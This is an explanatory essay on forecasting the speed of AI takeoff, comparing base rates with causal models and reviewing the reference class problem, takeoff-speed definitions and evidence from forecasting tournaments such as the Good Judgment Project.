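# Combining base rates and causal models in forecasts of AI takeoff

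## Base rates, causal models and the meaning of takeoff speed

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Views on how long it will last range from weeks to more than a decade, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). A forecaster can estimate the length from how fast comparable changes happened in the past, or by working out what drives AI progress and calculating what follows once AI systems do the research themselves. Psychologists have studied the difference between these approaches since the 1970s, and the usual example is a project in Israel to write a textbook.

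In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes leading a team that was writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some sample lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long they would need to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. Yet his own written estimate, minutes earlier, had been as hopeful as everyone else's.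 The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, when the ministry had lost interest.

Fox's 40 percent is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases. The reference class is that set, here the curriculum teams he remembered. Forecasting from a reference class is called the outside view. The team's two-year estimates came from the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as how many chapters the team had planned and how long the first two had taken. A causal model (or mechanistic model) makes this kind of reasoning explicit by forecasting from the parts and causes that produce the outcome. The team's implicit model included only one cause, writing speed, and left out the divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies that delayed the project.

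One project is weak evidence, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's range a fluke. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky 1977, published 1979) makes a better and more general argument. It separates "singular" information about the case from "distributional" information about how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Tversky argued that planners neglect distributional information and underestimate time and cost, even when they are penalized for doing so. This happens partly because small risks add up. A building finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If twenty independent things could go wrong, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent, although each alone looks safe to ignore. Records of how long past buildings took already include such delays, whatever caused them.

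Kahneman and Tversky wrote of an "internal" and an "external approach". The current terms, "inside view" and "outside view", come from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), in which Kahneman and Lovallo blamed overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view because it ties predictions to plans and scenarios. Kahneman credits himself and Tversky with coining the terms, but Lovallo says in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that he and Kahneman came up with them around 1993. The 1993 paper's version of the curriculum story, reprinted in the post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, gives the same numbers as the later one.

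### The dispute over "outside view"

People who forecast AI adopted the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and broadened their meaning. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed methods he had heard people call the outside view, including using reference classes, extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods by feel, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both this list and his matching list for the inside view. He guessed that only a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He worried that people were using the term to give hunches the good reputation that reference classes had earned in forecasting research. He proposed dropping both terms and naming the method instead.

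Reviewers of the post disagreed. One thought many of the listed uses were valid and the underlying idea was broader than reference classes. Another argued that each list is coherent because methods on the outside list involve looking for patterns in what has been observed, while methods on the inside list involve causal reasoning and rely on claims about mechanisms. On this reading, most of the outside list is still loosely statistical reasoning from past cases. That fits trend extrapolation and any prior probability taken from past frequencies, but it poorly describes distrusting strange ideas, which requires no past cases.

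The second reviewer also conceded that "outside view" overstates the strength of one argument about takeoff, the economist Robin Hanson's comparison of the arrival of AI with the transitions to agriculture and industry. Two earlier transitions make an analogy rather than a reference class, a term that Kokotajlo's post, after a correction from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reserves for larger samples and closer resemblance. "Inside view" and "outside view" can also confuse readers because some people, as EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes, use them for a person's own judgment before and after allowing for what others think. "Base rate" and "causal model" are safer terms because readers can ask anyone who uses them which cases or which causes they mean.

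### Measures of takeoff speed

The terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff are also ambiguous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human-level to superintelligent. He called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. This classification doesn't specify when to start and stop measuring.

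Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses more precise endpoints. Its main measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary workflow changes would be profitable and an organization could make them within a year if it tried. There must also be enough computing power to replace all the people doing those tasks. According to the blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expects the interval to last about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. That is moderate on Bostrom's scale, though other people had called the same sort of path slow.

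A second quantity is the acceleration factor, the current pace of AI progress divided by its pace in an earlier period. At a factor of 3, AI advances as far in four months as it used to in a year. The factor means little unless the forecaster states the baseline period and what counts as progress. More research effort does not necessarily raise the factor. Sarma and colleagues point out that if ideas are getting harder to find, AI could take over a growing share of the research and only keep progress at its present pace.

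The third measure is economic. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Davidson turns this into a ratio between successive doubling times. If one doubling takes eight years and the next takes two, the ratio is 4. He calls a takeoff fast if the ratio is 4 or more and slow if it is 2 or less.

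These measures can disagree about the same future. Suppose that human workers produce 100 units a year, that AI output adds to theirs, and that AI output grows tenfold every year because the technology improves at a steady rate. The acceleration factor is 1 throughout, so on that measure there is no takeoff. But in the year after AI output reaches 12.5 units, total output doubles from 112.5 units to 225. Total output had grown by only an eighth in the four years before that doubling, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

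*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI can improve gradually and still have little effect on output until just before it dominates. A commenter replied that the result depends on the growth rate. If AI output triples each year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI already matches human output. Over the previous four years, AI's growth from almost nothing and ordinary growth in the human economy together double total output, so the takeoff counts as slow. The commenter added that people and AI systems would probably complement each other, which would slow the takeoff further.

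AI capabilities can also rise quickly without a matching change in the economy. Davidson describes a case in which regulation and safety concerns keep AI out of most of the economy for decades. Physical limits could have a similar effect. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labor raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of physical capital stay fixed. He thinks AI's effect on the world is probably more important than its capabilities but is harder to forecast, and he trusts his framework mainly for capabilities.

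Each measure of takeoff speed therefore needs its own base rate. For Christiano's definition, the relevant record is the history of world output. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two apparent cases in that history where growth sped up more abruptly than in a slow takeoff, both before 3000 BC and both based on rough estimates of ancient output. For the time a machine takes to get from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them, a closer comparison is how quickly AI systems went from weak to expert performance in particular fields. A base rate for an acceleration factor should come from research fields where the speed of progress changed.

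### Scores and simple benchmarks

Finding out whether base rates, causal models or a blend works better requires scoring forecasts against what happened. The most common score for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles these figures. A score on a single question is mostly luck, so comparisons need many questions.

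A forecast's score also needs to be compared with a baseline. Two common baselines are trend extrapolation, which continues the recent rate of change, and the no-change forecast, which assumes the latest value will persist. Both are easy to produce, so a complicated model adds nothing if it cannot beat them.

Sarma and colleagues report figures that show how far a no-change forecast can differ from trend extrapolation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete on its own half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR put it at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The no-change forecast for a year later is still about five hours, while trend extrapolation gives about sixteen.

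Extending a steady doubling time into the future assumes that progress will not accelerate. Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolation cannot predict a break in the trend, and the takeoff dispute is about whether AI research will produce such a break. Trend extrapolation may therefore score well for years and then fail when takeoff starts. Until then, a forecaster who expected acceleration too early would have the worse record.

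### No precedent and no track record

Kokotajlo's post opens with an exchange in which somebody told him that any attempt to understand a takeoff must use the outside view, since nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would be far more useful if there had been many takeoffs to count. Kahneman and Tversky at least partly support him. They described some prediction problems as essentially unique, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia or the demand for nuclear energy in 2000, and wrote that in such cases the expert must rely on information about the case itself.

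But the causal models of takeoff have hardly any track record either. Sarma and colleagues observe that general AI is a one-time event that had not yet occurred, so no forecast of its arrival had been scored. Nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested Davidson's model, and its output depends heavily on how fast AI takes over research tasks, which is very uncertain. Skill at predicting next year's test results may not carry over to predicting an event without precedent.

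One obvious way to combine base rates and causal models is to average their estimates. Kokotajlo objects to the usual practice of choosing the weights by intuition, and he denies that forecasting tournaments support it. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a more definite procedure, in which the forecaster moves a case-specific estimate toward the average of its reference class, and moves it further the less predictable the outcome is. They warned that nobody had yet tested this systematically. The two inputs it requires are also hard to obtain for takeoff. The average has to come from cases that only partly resemble takeoff, and the measure of predictability has to come from forecasts of other things.

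## How to choose a reference class

Kahneman argued in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view will show roughly where the answer lies if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. His own team had an easy choice because Fox knew of other curriculum teams that had reached the same stage. But most cases fit into several classes with different base rates, and philosophers call the difficulty of picking one the reference class problem.

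Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid to enter. Ten of the people there were boy scouts, and nine of those paid. Three were Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred, who attended, is a Canadian and a scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99 percent if the class is everyone at the rodeo, 10 percent if it is the scouts and 33 percent if it is the Canadians. (The counts happen to give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer belonged to both groups, and Alfred was the only person who did. Real records seldom allow such a check.)

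### Why no rule removes the choice

The logician John Venn described the problem in 1876, writing that every individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The forecaster Ryan Beck quotes the passage in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay for the prediction site Metaculus. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable data. That doesn't help with Alfred, the only Canadian scout. There are data on scouts and on Canadians, but neither group contains the other, so the rule can't be used to choose between them. The rule also leaves the forecaster to decide how many cases make the data reliable.

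Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, wanted a class so uniform that dividing it further would never change the probability. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can confirm this with finite data, since it would mean checking every possible division. They add that using a statistical model doesn't solve the problem. A model trained on past cases groups similar ones automatically, but two equally accurate models can give the same person very different probabilities.

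Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of this problem affect not only the frequency interpretation of probability but also the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Someone who believes something to degree 0.3 still has to decide which records that number should be based on.

The problem shrinks when forecasters make many predictions of the same kind. Suppose two hospital models disagree about 1,000 patients, with the first predicting an average readmission risk of 30 percent and the second 10 percent. Those patients themselves form a reference class. If 28 percent of them are readmitted, the second model's estimate was too low, and its builders can correct it. Roth and Tolbert show that two models therefore cannot remain equally well justified while differing greatly about a large share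 of the population. But this remedy requires repeated outcomes, and a forecast of AI takeoff concerns a single event.

### Narrow classes, broad classes and partial pooling

Venn also saw that a more specialized class fits the case better but soon has too few statistics. A life insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year could use the death rate of everyone it has ever insured. That rate would be precise, but most of those people are unlike her. Restricting the class to people of her age improves the fit. Adding her sex, weight and medical conditions improves it further, but each restriction removes people, until only Alice is left. The observed rate becomes much less precise as the class shrinks. If the true rate of some outcome is 40 percent, the standard error of the observed rate is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 cases and about 24 points with four.

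A forecaster also has to choose how far back to look. Beck describes a forecaster early in the COVID-19 pandemic who wanted the base rate of annual inflation above 5 percent. Inflation had been that high in 15 of the previous 73 years, or about 20 percent of the time, but in none of the previous 30. Beck warns that a base rate of zero is rarely sensible. A common correction, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary year with high inflation and one without, which turns zero out of 30 into one out of 32, or 3 percent. Neither record had much to do with a global pandemic, and Beck admits that he stuck too closely to base rates and missed the surge in inflation.

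A forecaster who has both a narrow class and a broad one does not have to discard either. Partial pooling pulls the small class's average toward that of the larger class, and pulls harder when the small class has fewer cases. Suppose that 40 percent of all past projects ran late, but that three of the four most similar to a new project did, which is 75 percent. The forecaster treats the larger class as if it supplied *k* extra cases at its own average rate:

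pooled rate = (*n* × small-class rate + *k* × large-class rate) ÷ (*n* + *k*)

*n* is the number of cases in the small class. With *k* at 5, the pooled rate is (3 + 2) ÷ 9, or about 56 percent. If 30 of 40 projects in the small class had run late, the same 75 percent would fall only to 71 percent.

The right *k* depends on how much the true rates of small classes differ. If the true rates for different kinds of project have a mean of 40 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, *k* is 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2² − 1 = 5. If the standard deviation is only 10 points, *k* rises to 23 and the estimate from the four similar projects drops to 45 percent.

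This is the procedure that Kahneman and Tversky recommended for a single case, applied to a class. It has two limits that matter for takeoff. First, the forecaster must still choose the small class, because pooling the scouts with the whole rodeo gives Alfred a different probability than pooling the Canadians with it. Second, measuring the spread between small classes requires several of them with known averages, so with only two or three historical transitions, *k* is mostly a guess.

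### Tests of how to choose

Evidence on how to choose a reference class comes mainly from business. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied private-equity investment decisions and found that forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies the decision maker already knew.

Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, tested how closely the cases in a class should match. They drew on interviews with 76 project managers about which properties, such as industry or size, best identify similar projects. They took the six best properties and sorted 52 real projects into classes using between one and six of them. Then they corrected the original estimates for the errors that planners had made on other projects in the same class. Their preliminary results give the average improvement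 in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Properties matched | Time forecasts | Cost forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 6.89 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 3.15 |

Matching projects on more properties helped, up to five. Results were slightly worse with six, but 52 projects are too few to establish the best number. Even if each property had only two levels, five properties would divide the projects into up to 32 classes, averaging fewer than two projects each. The journal article that followed, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), warns that adding properties shrinks the classes and makes the results less reliable. Which properties the forecaster combines also matters.

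How a forecaster uses a reference class can matter more than how closely the class matches the case being forecast. When Servranckx and colleagues also included the variance of past errors in the correction, the forecasts became worse than the uncorrected ones at every level of matching. With matching on five properties, time forecasts lost 4.21 points instead of gaining 6.89. They suggest that this version probably overcorrected, making the estimates too pessimistic.

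### The argument over misuse

When there are few cases and many possible classes, a forecaster can pick the class that gives the desired answer. On a mailing list in 2005, Hanson suggested forecasting unprecedented events by collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), objected that Hanson had invented this class after asking the question, with a good idea of what he would find. He asked why Hanson had not used predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He added that no ready-made list of the cases existed, so people would tend to recall successes or failures depending on what they wanted to show. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term "outside view" for questions where somebody can look up the last dozen attempts at nearly the same thing.

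In the same exchange, Hanson replied that people forecast so poorly from the inside view that they usually do much better with an outside view, even a rough one. He compared the outside view to simple linear models, which often beat expert intuition although the world isn't linear. He conceded that leaving out cases because of their effect on the forecast may bias the forecast.

Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), later accused some people who used the term "outside view" of trying to end discussion. He accepted the experiments behind it. Japanese students, for example, expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they had with earlier essays. He thought such a student should predict finishing one day before again and ignore reasons why this time will be different. But the experiments involved many similar cases,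 and he saw no reason to think they justified ignoring arguments about self-improving AI. In that debate, each side could name a different reference class and declare the matter closed, which he called "reference class tennis."

*The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, makes fun of choosing a reference class by resemblance. Plato argues that the dead must wake because death resembles sleep, and his opponent asks why death isn't more like a candle burning out. Neither can show which resemblance matters, whereas a claim about internal causes can at least be tested. Plato reasonably replies that two people arguing about causes may agree on something false, and that one of the rival outside views might still be more accurate.

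Hanson replied in the comments on the 2010 post that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length, but thought they relied on poorly grounded abstractions. He suggested comparing how reliable each side's concepts had been when other people used them. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson didn't usually try to halt discussion, but maintained that he had done so in one post, *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). In that post Hanson warned that errors accumulate quickly when people reason about details, and told readers to expect "excuses" for treating AI as an exception. Yet later that year he put the chance that his own series of growth transitions would not continue at between a quarter and a half, which left plenty of room to discuss whether he was using the right base rate.

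Yudkowsky's alternative was to reason about causes but claim much less. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he wrote that engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before launch because they can predict how each part will behave. For projects that resemble one another and often hit unforeseen trouble, he preferred to rely on how past projects had gone. When something is new and the underlying causes have changed, he recommended a "weak inside view," which means working through the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the arguments heavily favor one side. For example, Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, depended on human engineers. He argued that progress ought to speed up if better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced them, but he declined to say by how much.

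This method has no track record to compare with that of reference classes. Yudkowsky himself could not think of a historical case in which the two had conflicted. The method also cannot forecast takeoff speed on its own, because it gives a direction but not a size. A forecaster can still use it to decide which side of a base rate to favor.

Causal knowledge can also show where a class ends. *The Outside View isn’t magic* (2017) uses the example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Schools rewarded for test scores find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. Knowing why this happens lets a forecaster spot exceptions. A central bank can aim at economic growth without shoe factories falsifying their sales, because no single factory affects the total enough to gain from doing so. A forecaster who only counted past failures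 of targets would have no reason to put the central bank in a different class.

In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), Manheim, a superforecaster (someone whose forecasts were among the most accurate in earlier scored tournaments), argues that every reference class comes from some model of the world, and he advises consulting many classes. To estimate how long Kim Jong-un will live, a demographer might start with North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68. Someone else might look at Kim's family: his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A political scientist might prefer dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons program, a class that contains only Kim.

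A commenter agreed, but thought it was harder to decide which classes to keep and how much weight to give each. Some apply less well or break more easily, and some are so correlated that including both counts the same evidence twice. A selected and weighted set can often do much better than a plain average, and sometimes nearly all the weight belongs on one model. Manheim doubted that weights were the right answer. He expected combining reference classes with causal understanding to work better than only searching for better classes. As evidence, he offered an anecdote from a tournament in which he copied the probabilities implied by options prices on questions about asset prices, and easily beat superforecasters who had built models from historical data.

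### Four checks on a class

The forecaster should write down a rule for which cases belong in the class before looking up how they turned out. This is nearly impossible for famous historical events, since anyone proposing the industrial revolution as a precedent already knows how it went. The next best option is to apply several reasonable rules and report the full range of base rates, as Beck did with inflation.

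A reference class should include failures. If Fox had remembered only the curriculum teams that finished, he would still have estimated seven to ten years for the project, but he would have missed the 40 percent chance of never finishing. Technologies that stalled are likewise easier to forget than those that changed the world.

The cases should also resemble the new one in the causes that affect the outcome. Beck suggests asking whether underlying conditions have changed dramatically. When in doubt, he suggests keeping the base rate, because it reflects influences that nobody has thought to list. For takeoff, the obvious change is that AI systems would do research that people did in every earlier case. A forecaster who rejects a class for that reason should be able to explain how the change would affect the outcome.

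Finally, the record must measure the same quantity as the forecast. Manheim noted that when Tesla shares cost $1,800, they had spent 90 percent of the previous year between $200 and $1,000, but this range was useless for predicting the price six months later. If a forecaster treats the price as a random walk, the useful record is how much the price of such shares tends to change. Similarly, using the history of world output to forecast the acceleration factor, a measure of takeoff speed, would require an estimate of how much output rises when research speeds up, and that estimate has its own error.

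## Starting from a base rate and adjusting it: evidence from forecasting tournaments

A base rate gives a forecaster a starting probability. The simplest way to bring in causal knowledge is to adjust that probability for differences between the new case and past ones. The forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how large the adjustment should be. The best evidence on how well adjusting a base rate works comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same questions and the organizers score them.

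### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. Suppose the base rate is 10 percent and a forecaster finds evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen. The odds triple from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25 percent. If the evidence were instead three times as likely when the event won't happen, the odds would fall to 1:27, or a little under 4 percent.

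Past cases supply the starting odds. The likelihood ratio usually has to come from a causal model, because estimating it requires some idea of what tends to happen before such an event and what happens otherwise. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues) gives an example from a 2019 tournament run by the US intelligence community. Forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile that summer. One noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. Another wrote that Kim Jong-un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. This should change the odds only if he is more likely to feel ignored before a launch than at other times. If he feels ignored most of the time, the ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should hardly move, however plausible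 the psychology is.

Forecasters can easily count evidence twice. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise a forecast from 10 percent to 50 percent. If the second is a newspaper report repeating the first, the forecast should rise only to 25 percent. Forecasters can also double-count by adjusting for something the base rate already includes, such as ordinary delays in past projects.

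### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing how well experts forecast without this discipline, and described the project in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. Participants rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*).

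The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than both the experts and the rules. Collins's review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* identifies these models as autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a series from its own past values and those of related series. They therefore did something like combining a base rate with a causal model, though the links between series are statistical and need not be causal.

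Tetlock thought that experts went wrong partly by giving high probabilities to rare events. Their hunches about causes made some scenarios easy to imagine, and they neglected how often such things happened. Some experts, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, applied one big idea to everything, were unusually confident and did worse than chance. Others, whom he called foxes, drew on many sources, talked in probabilities and often qualified their arguments. The foxes beat chance and sometimes beat simple extrapolation, but not by much.

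In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock later objected to the idea that his results show that experts are useless. He says that on some kinds of question they know less than they think, and on others they struggle to beat minimal benchmarks. The study compared unaided judgment with mechanical rules, but it did not test whether experts would have done better by starting from a base rate and adjusting it.

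### The Good Judgment training experiments

A later project came closer to testing that. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, ran a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them. Each year it gave them 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Volunteers chose which to answer and could revise their forecasts until the question closed.

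The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none. In the first year it offered two kinds of training, each taking less than an hour. Probability training taught people to find comparison classes (also called reference classes) and base rates, to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for biases such as overconfidence. Scenario training, which was closer to causal modeling, taught people to imagine different futures, challenge their assumptions, identify the main causal drivers, and consider the best and worst cases. Scenario training resembled the training that intelligence analysts already received.

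From the second year the project combined the two into one course, and in the third it added material on political causes, such as who holds power and which institutional rules matter. The project scored forecasts with the doubled Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, and compared people on the same questions so that nobody gained by choosing easy ones. These are the results for forecasters who answered more than 30 questions in a year:

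| Year | Training | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3 | Combined, with political causes | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4 | Combined, with political causes | 131 | 102 | 7% |

Forecasters who received an hour of training were more accurate over many months, in four separate years. The training probably caused the improvement, because the project assigned it at random. The gains were smaller after the project added political material, but so many other things changed between years that the smaller gains are weak evidence about the material's effect.

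The project taught causal thinking and base rates to separate groups only in its first year, so that year's results are the most relevant to combining base rates and causal models. People who learned to think about causal drivers improved as much as people who learned about base rates. This is evidence against the view that forecasters should ignore causes and rely only on how often similar events happened in the past.

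The tie may not be exact, however. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) analyzed a larger first-year sample of 1,593 people, including some who worked in teams or could see other people's forecasts. Scenario training again beat no training, but probability training beat scenario training (p = 0.026). Among people working alone, average scores in the middle two weeks of a question were 0.40 without training, 0.40 with scenario training and 0.36 with probability training. In the last week, both trained groups averaged 0.29 and the untrained group averaged 0.31.

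Neither course taught only its own method. Scenario training also warned people against predicting too much change and against giving competing outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. A forecaster who learns not to overpredict change will move closer to the base rate without looking one up. The project also had no group that reported unadjusted base rates, so its experiments can't show how much the adjustments helped.

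In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles from their training they had used in explaining a forecast. They classified 69 percent of the 6,714 explanations they submitted. Using comparison classes was associated with better scores, but using the principles about political causes, taken together, was not. Two principles were associated with worse scores. One of these was reviewing past mistakes, probably because people do this after forecasting badly.

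This correlation does not establish that looking for comparison classes improves forecasts, because the project randomized the training but not the use of each principle. More careful people may look for comparison classes and also forecast well for other reasons. People's reports of their own reasoning are also unreliable.

### What accurate forecasters write

To avoid relying on self-reports, Karvetski and colleagues measured the use of comparison classes from the text of forecasters' explanations. For each of 100 questions from the 2019 tournament, they picked one explanation that used a comparison class and one that didn't. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts, to tell the two kinds apart by how often words appeared. Pairing the explanations by question kept the classifier from learning that words like "gold" or "price" signal a comparison class merely because base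 rates are common in questions about prices. The most useful words included "year," "last," "average" and "highest." The classifier gave each new explanation a probability of containing a comparison class. On more than 300 further explanations, these probabilities correlated at 0.52 with one researcher's blind ratings, so the measure is useful but rough.

They also used an existing program to score "dialectical complexity," which is how much a writer engages with competing views. Its counterpart, "elaborative complexity," is how much a writer adds reasons for the same conclusion. These scores roughly capture the difference between Tetlock's foxes, who said "however," and his hedgehogs, who said "moreover."

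Among 485 paid forecasters in the 2019 tournament, the correlation with accuracy was 0.18 for comparison classes and 0.20 for dialectical complexity. In the Good Judgment data from 2011 to 2015, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. People who wrote more also tended to do better, but both measures predicted accuracy better than length did. In the 2019 data, elaborative complexity predicted accuracy no better than length, with a correlation of 0.11 compared with 0.12 for word count.

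A correlation of 0.32 means that the measure accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, while a correlation of 0.18 corresponds to about 3 percent. Still, the classifier's results correlated more strongly with accuracy than tick-box self-reports did. In the fourth Good Judgment year, the correlations were 0.33 for the classifier and 0.15 for self-reported use.

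The second measure matters as much as the first for adjusting a base rate. A forecaster who considers only reasons for raising the starting probability will raise it too far. Weighing opposing arguments is an informal way to estimate a likelihood ratio, because the forecaster has to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the event were not coming. This is one possible explanation for the result, but nobody tested it here.

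The Good Judgment Project assigned training and teamwork at random, so Karvetski and colleagues could estimate how each affected what people wrote. For explanations of equal length, training and teamwork each raised the classifier's estimated probability that an explanation used a comparison class by about 2 percentage points. Teamwork also raised dialectical complexity more than training did. Training made people more accurate and made them use comparison classes slightly more, but this doesn't show that the second change caused the first. A shift of 2 points seems too small to explain much of a 10 percent improvement in accuracy, though a noisy classifier will miss some of the change.

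The training may have worked in a more general way, by reducing noise, or random scatter, in the forecasts. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* summarizes a 2021 analysis by Satopää, Tetlock and others that divides forecasting errors into bias, missing information and noise. Most known ways of improving forecasts, including training, work mainly by reducing noise. Starting from a base rate plausibly does this too, since two people who start at 10 percent would probably disagree less than two who start with whatever number comes to mind.

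### The size of adjustments

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 Good Judgment forecasters who worked alone on up to 481 questions. They measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions that person had answered, and used those habits to predict accuracy on the other half. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed their forecast by 20 percentage points at a time. The project named the top 2 percent of forecasters each year superforecasters and put them in teams. They made about five forecasts per question and changed their forecasts by 11 points at a time.

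For someone who starts at 30 percent, a rise of 11 points requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and a rise of 20 points requires a ratio of about 2.3. Superforecasters therefore updated as though most news was weak evidence.

Forecasters who updated in smaller steps were more accurate, even after controlling for how often they updated. An untrained forecaster with average habits, including a typical step of 20 points, would score 0.36, where lower is better. The score would be 0.33 with a typical step of 10 points and 0.39 with one of 31 points.

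Deliberately making smaller updates would have made forecasts less accurate overall. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been up to 30 percent smaller or larger. Smaller updates made scores up to 4 percent worse. Updates 20 to 30 percent larger improved scores by 0.3 percent, and about 65 percent of forecasters would have gained from larger updates. People who made small updates did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. People who updated often started no better than anyone else but improved as the question went on.

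Some of these small steps require no news. Most of the questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, so the forecaster should steadily lower the probability as time passes without the event. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening within 90 days and is equally likely on any day, but hasn't happened after 60 days, the chance that it will happen in the remaining 30 is about 3.5 percent.

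Forecasters randomly assigned to training took steps that were 12 percent smaller on average than those of untrained forecasters, although nobody had told them to take small steps. Smaller steps statistically accounted for 29 percent of the effect of training on accuracy (95 percent confidence interval, 9 to 55 percent). That share is less certain than the effect itself because the project randomized training but not step size, so something else that training changed could have produced both smaller steps and better scores. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that training people to use stable base rates made them react less to striking details of the case, which would fit the link between small steps and good first forecasts.

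These results support working hardest on the starting probability, looking for evidence often, and adjusting the forecast as far as the evidence warrants. Shrinking every adjustment as a precaution would have made these forecasters less accurate.

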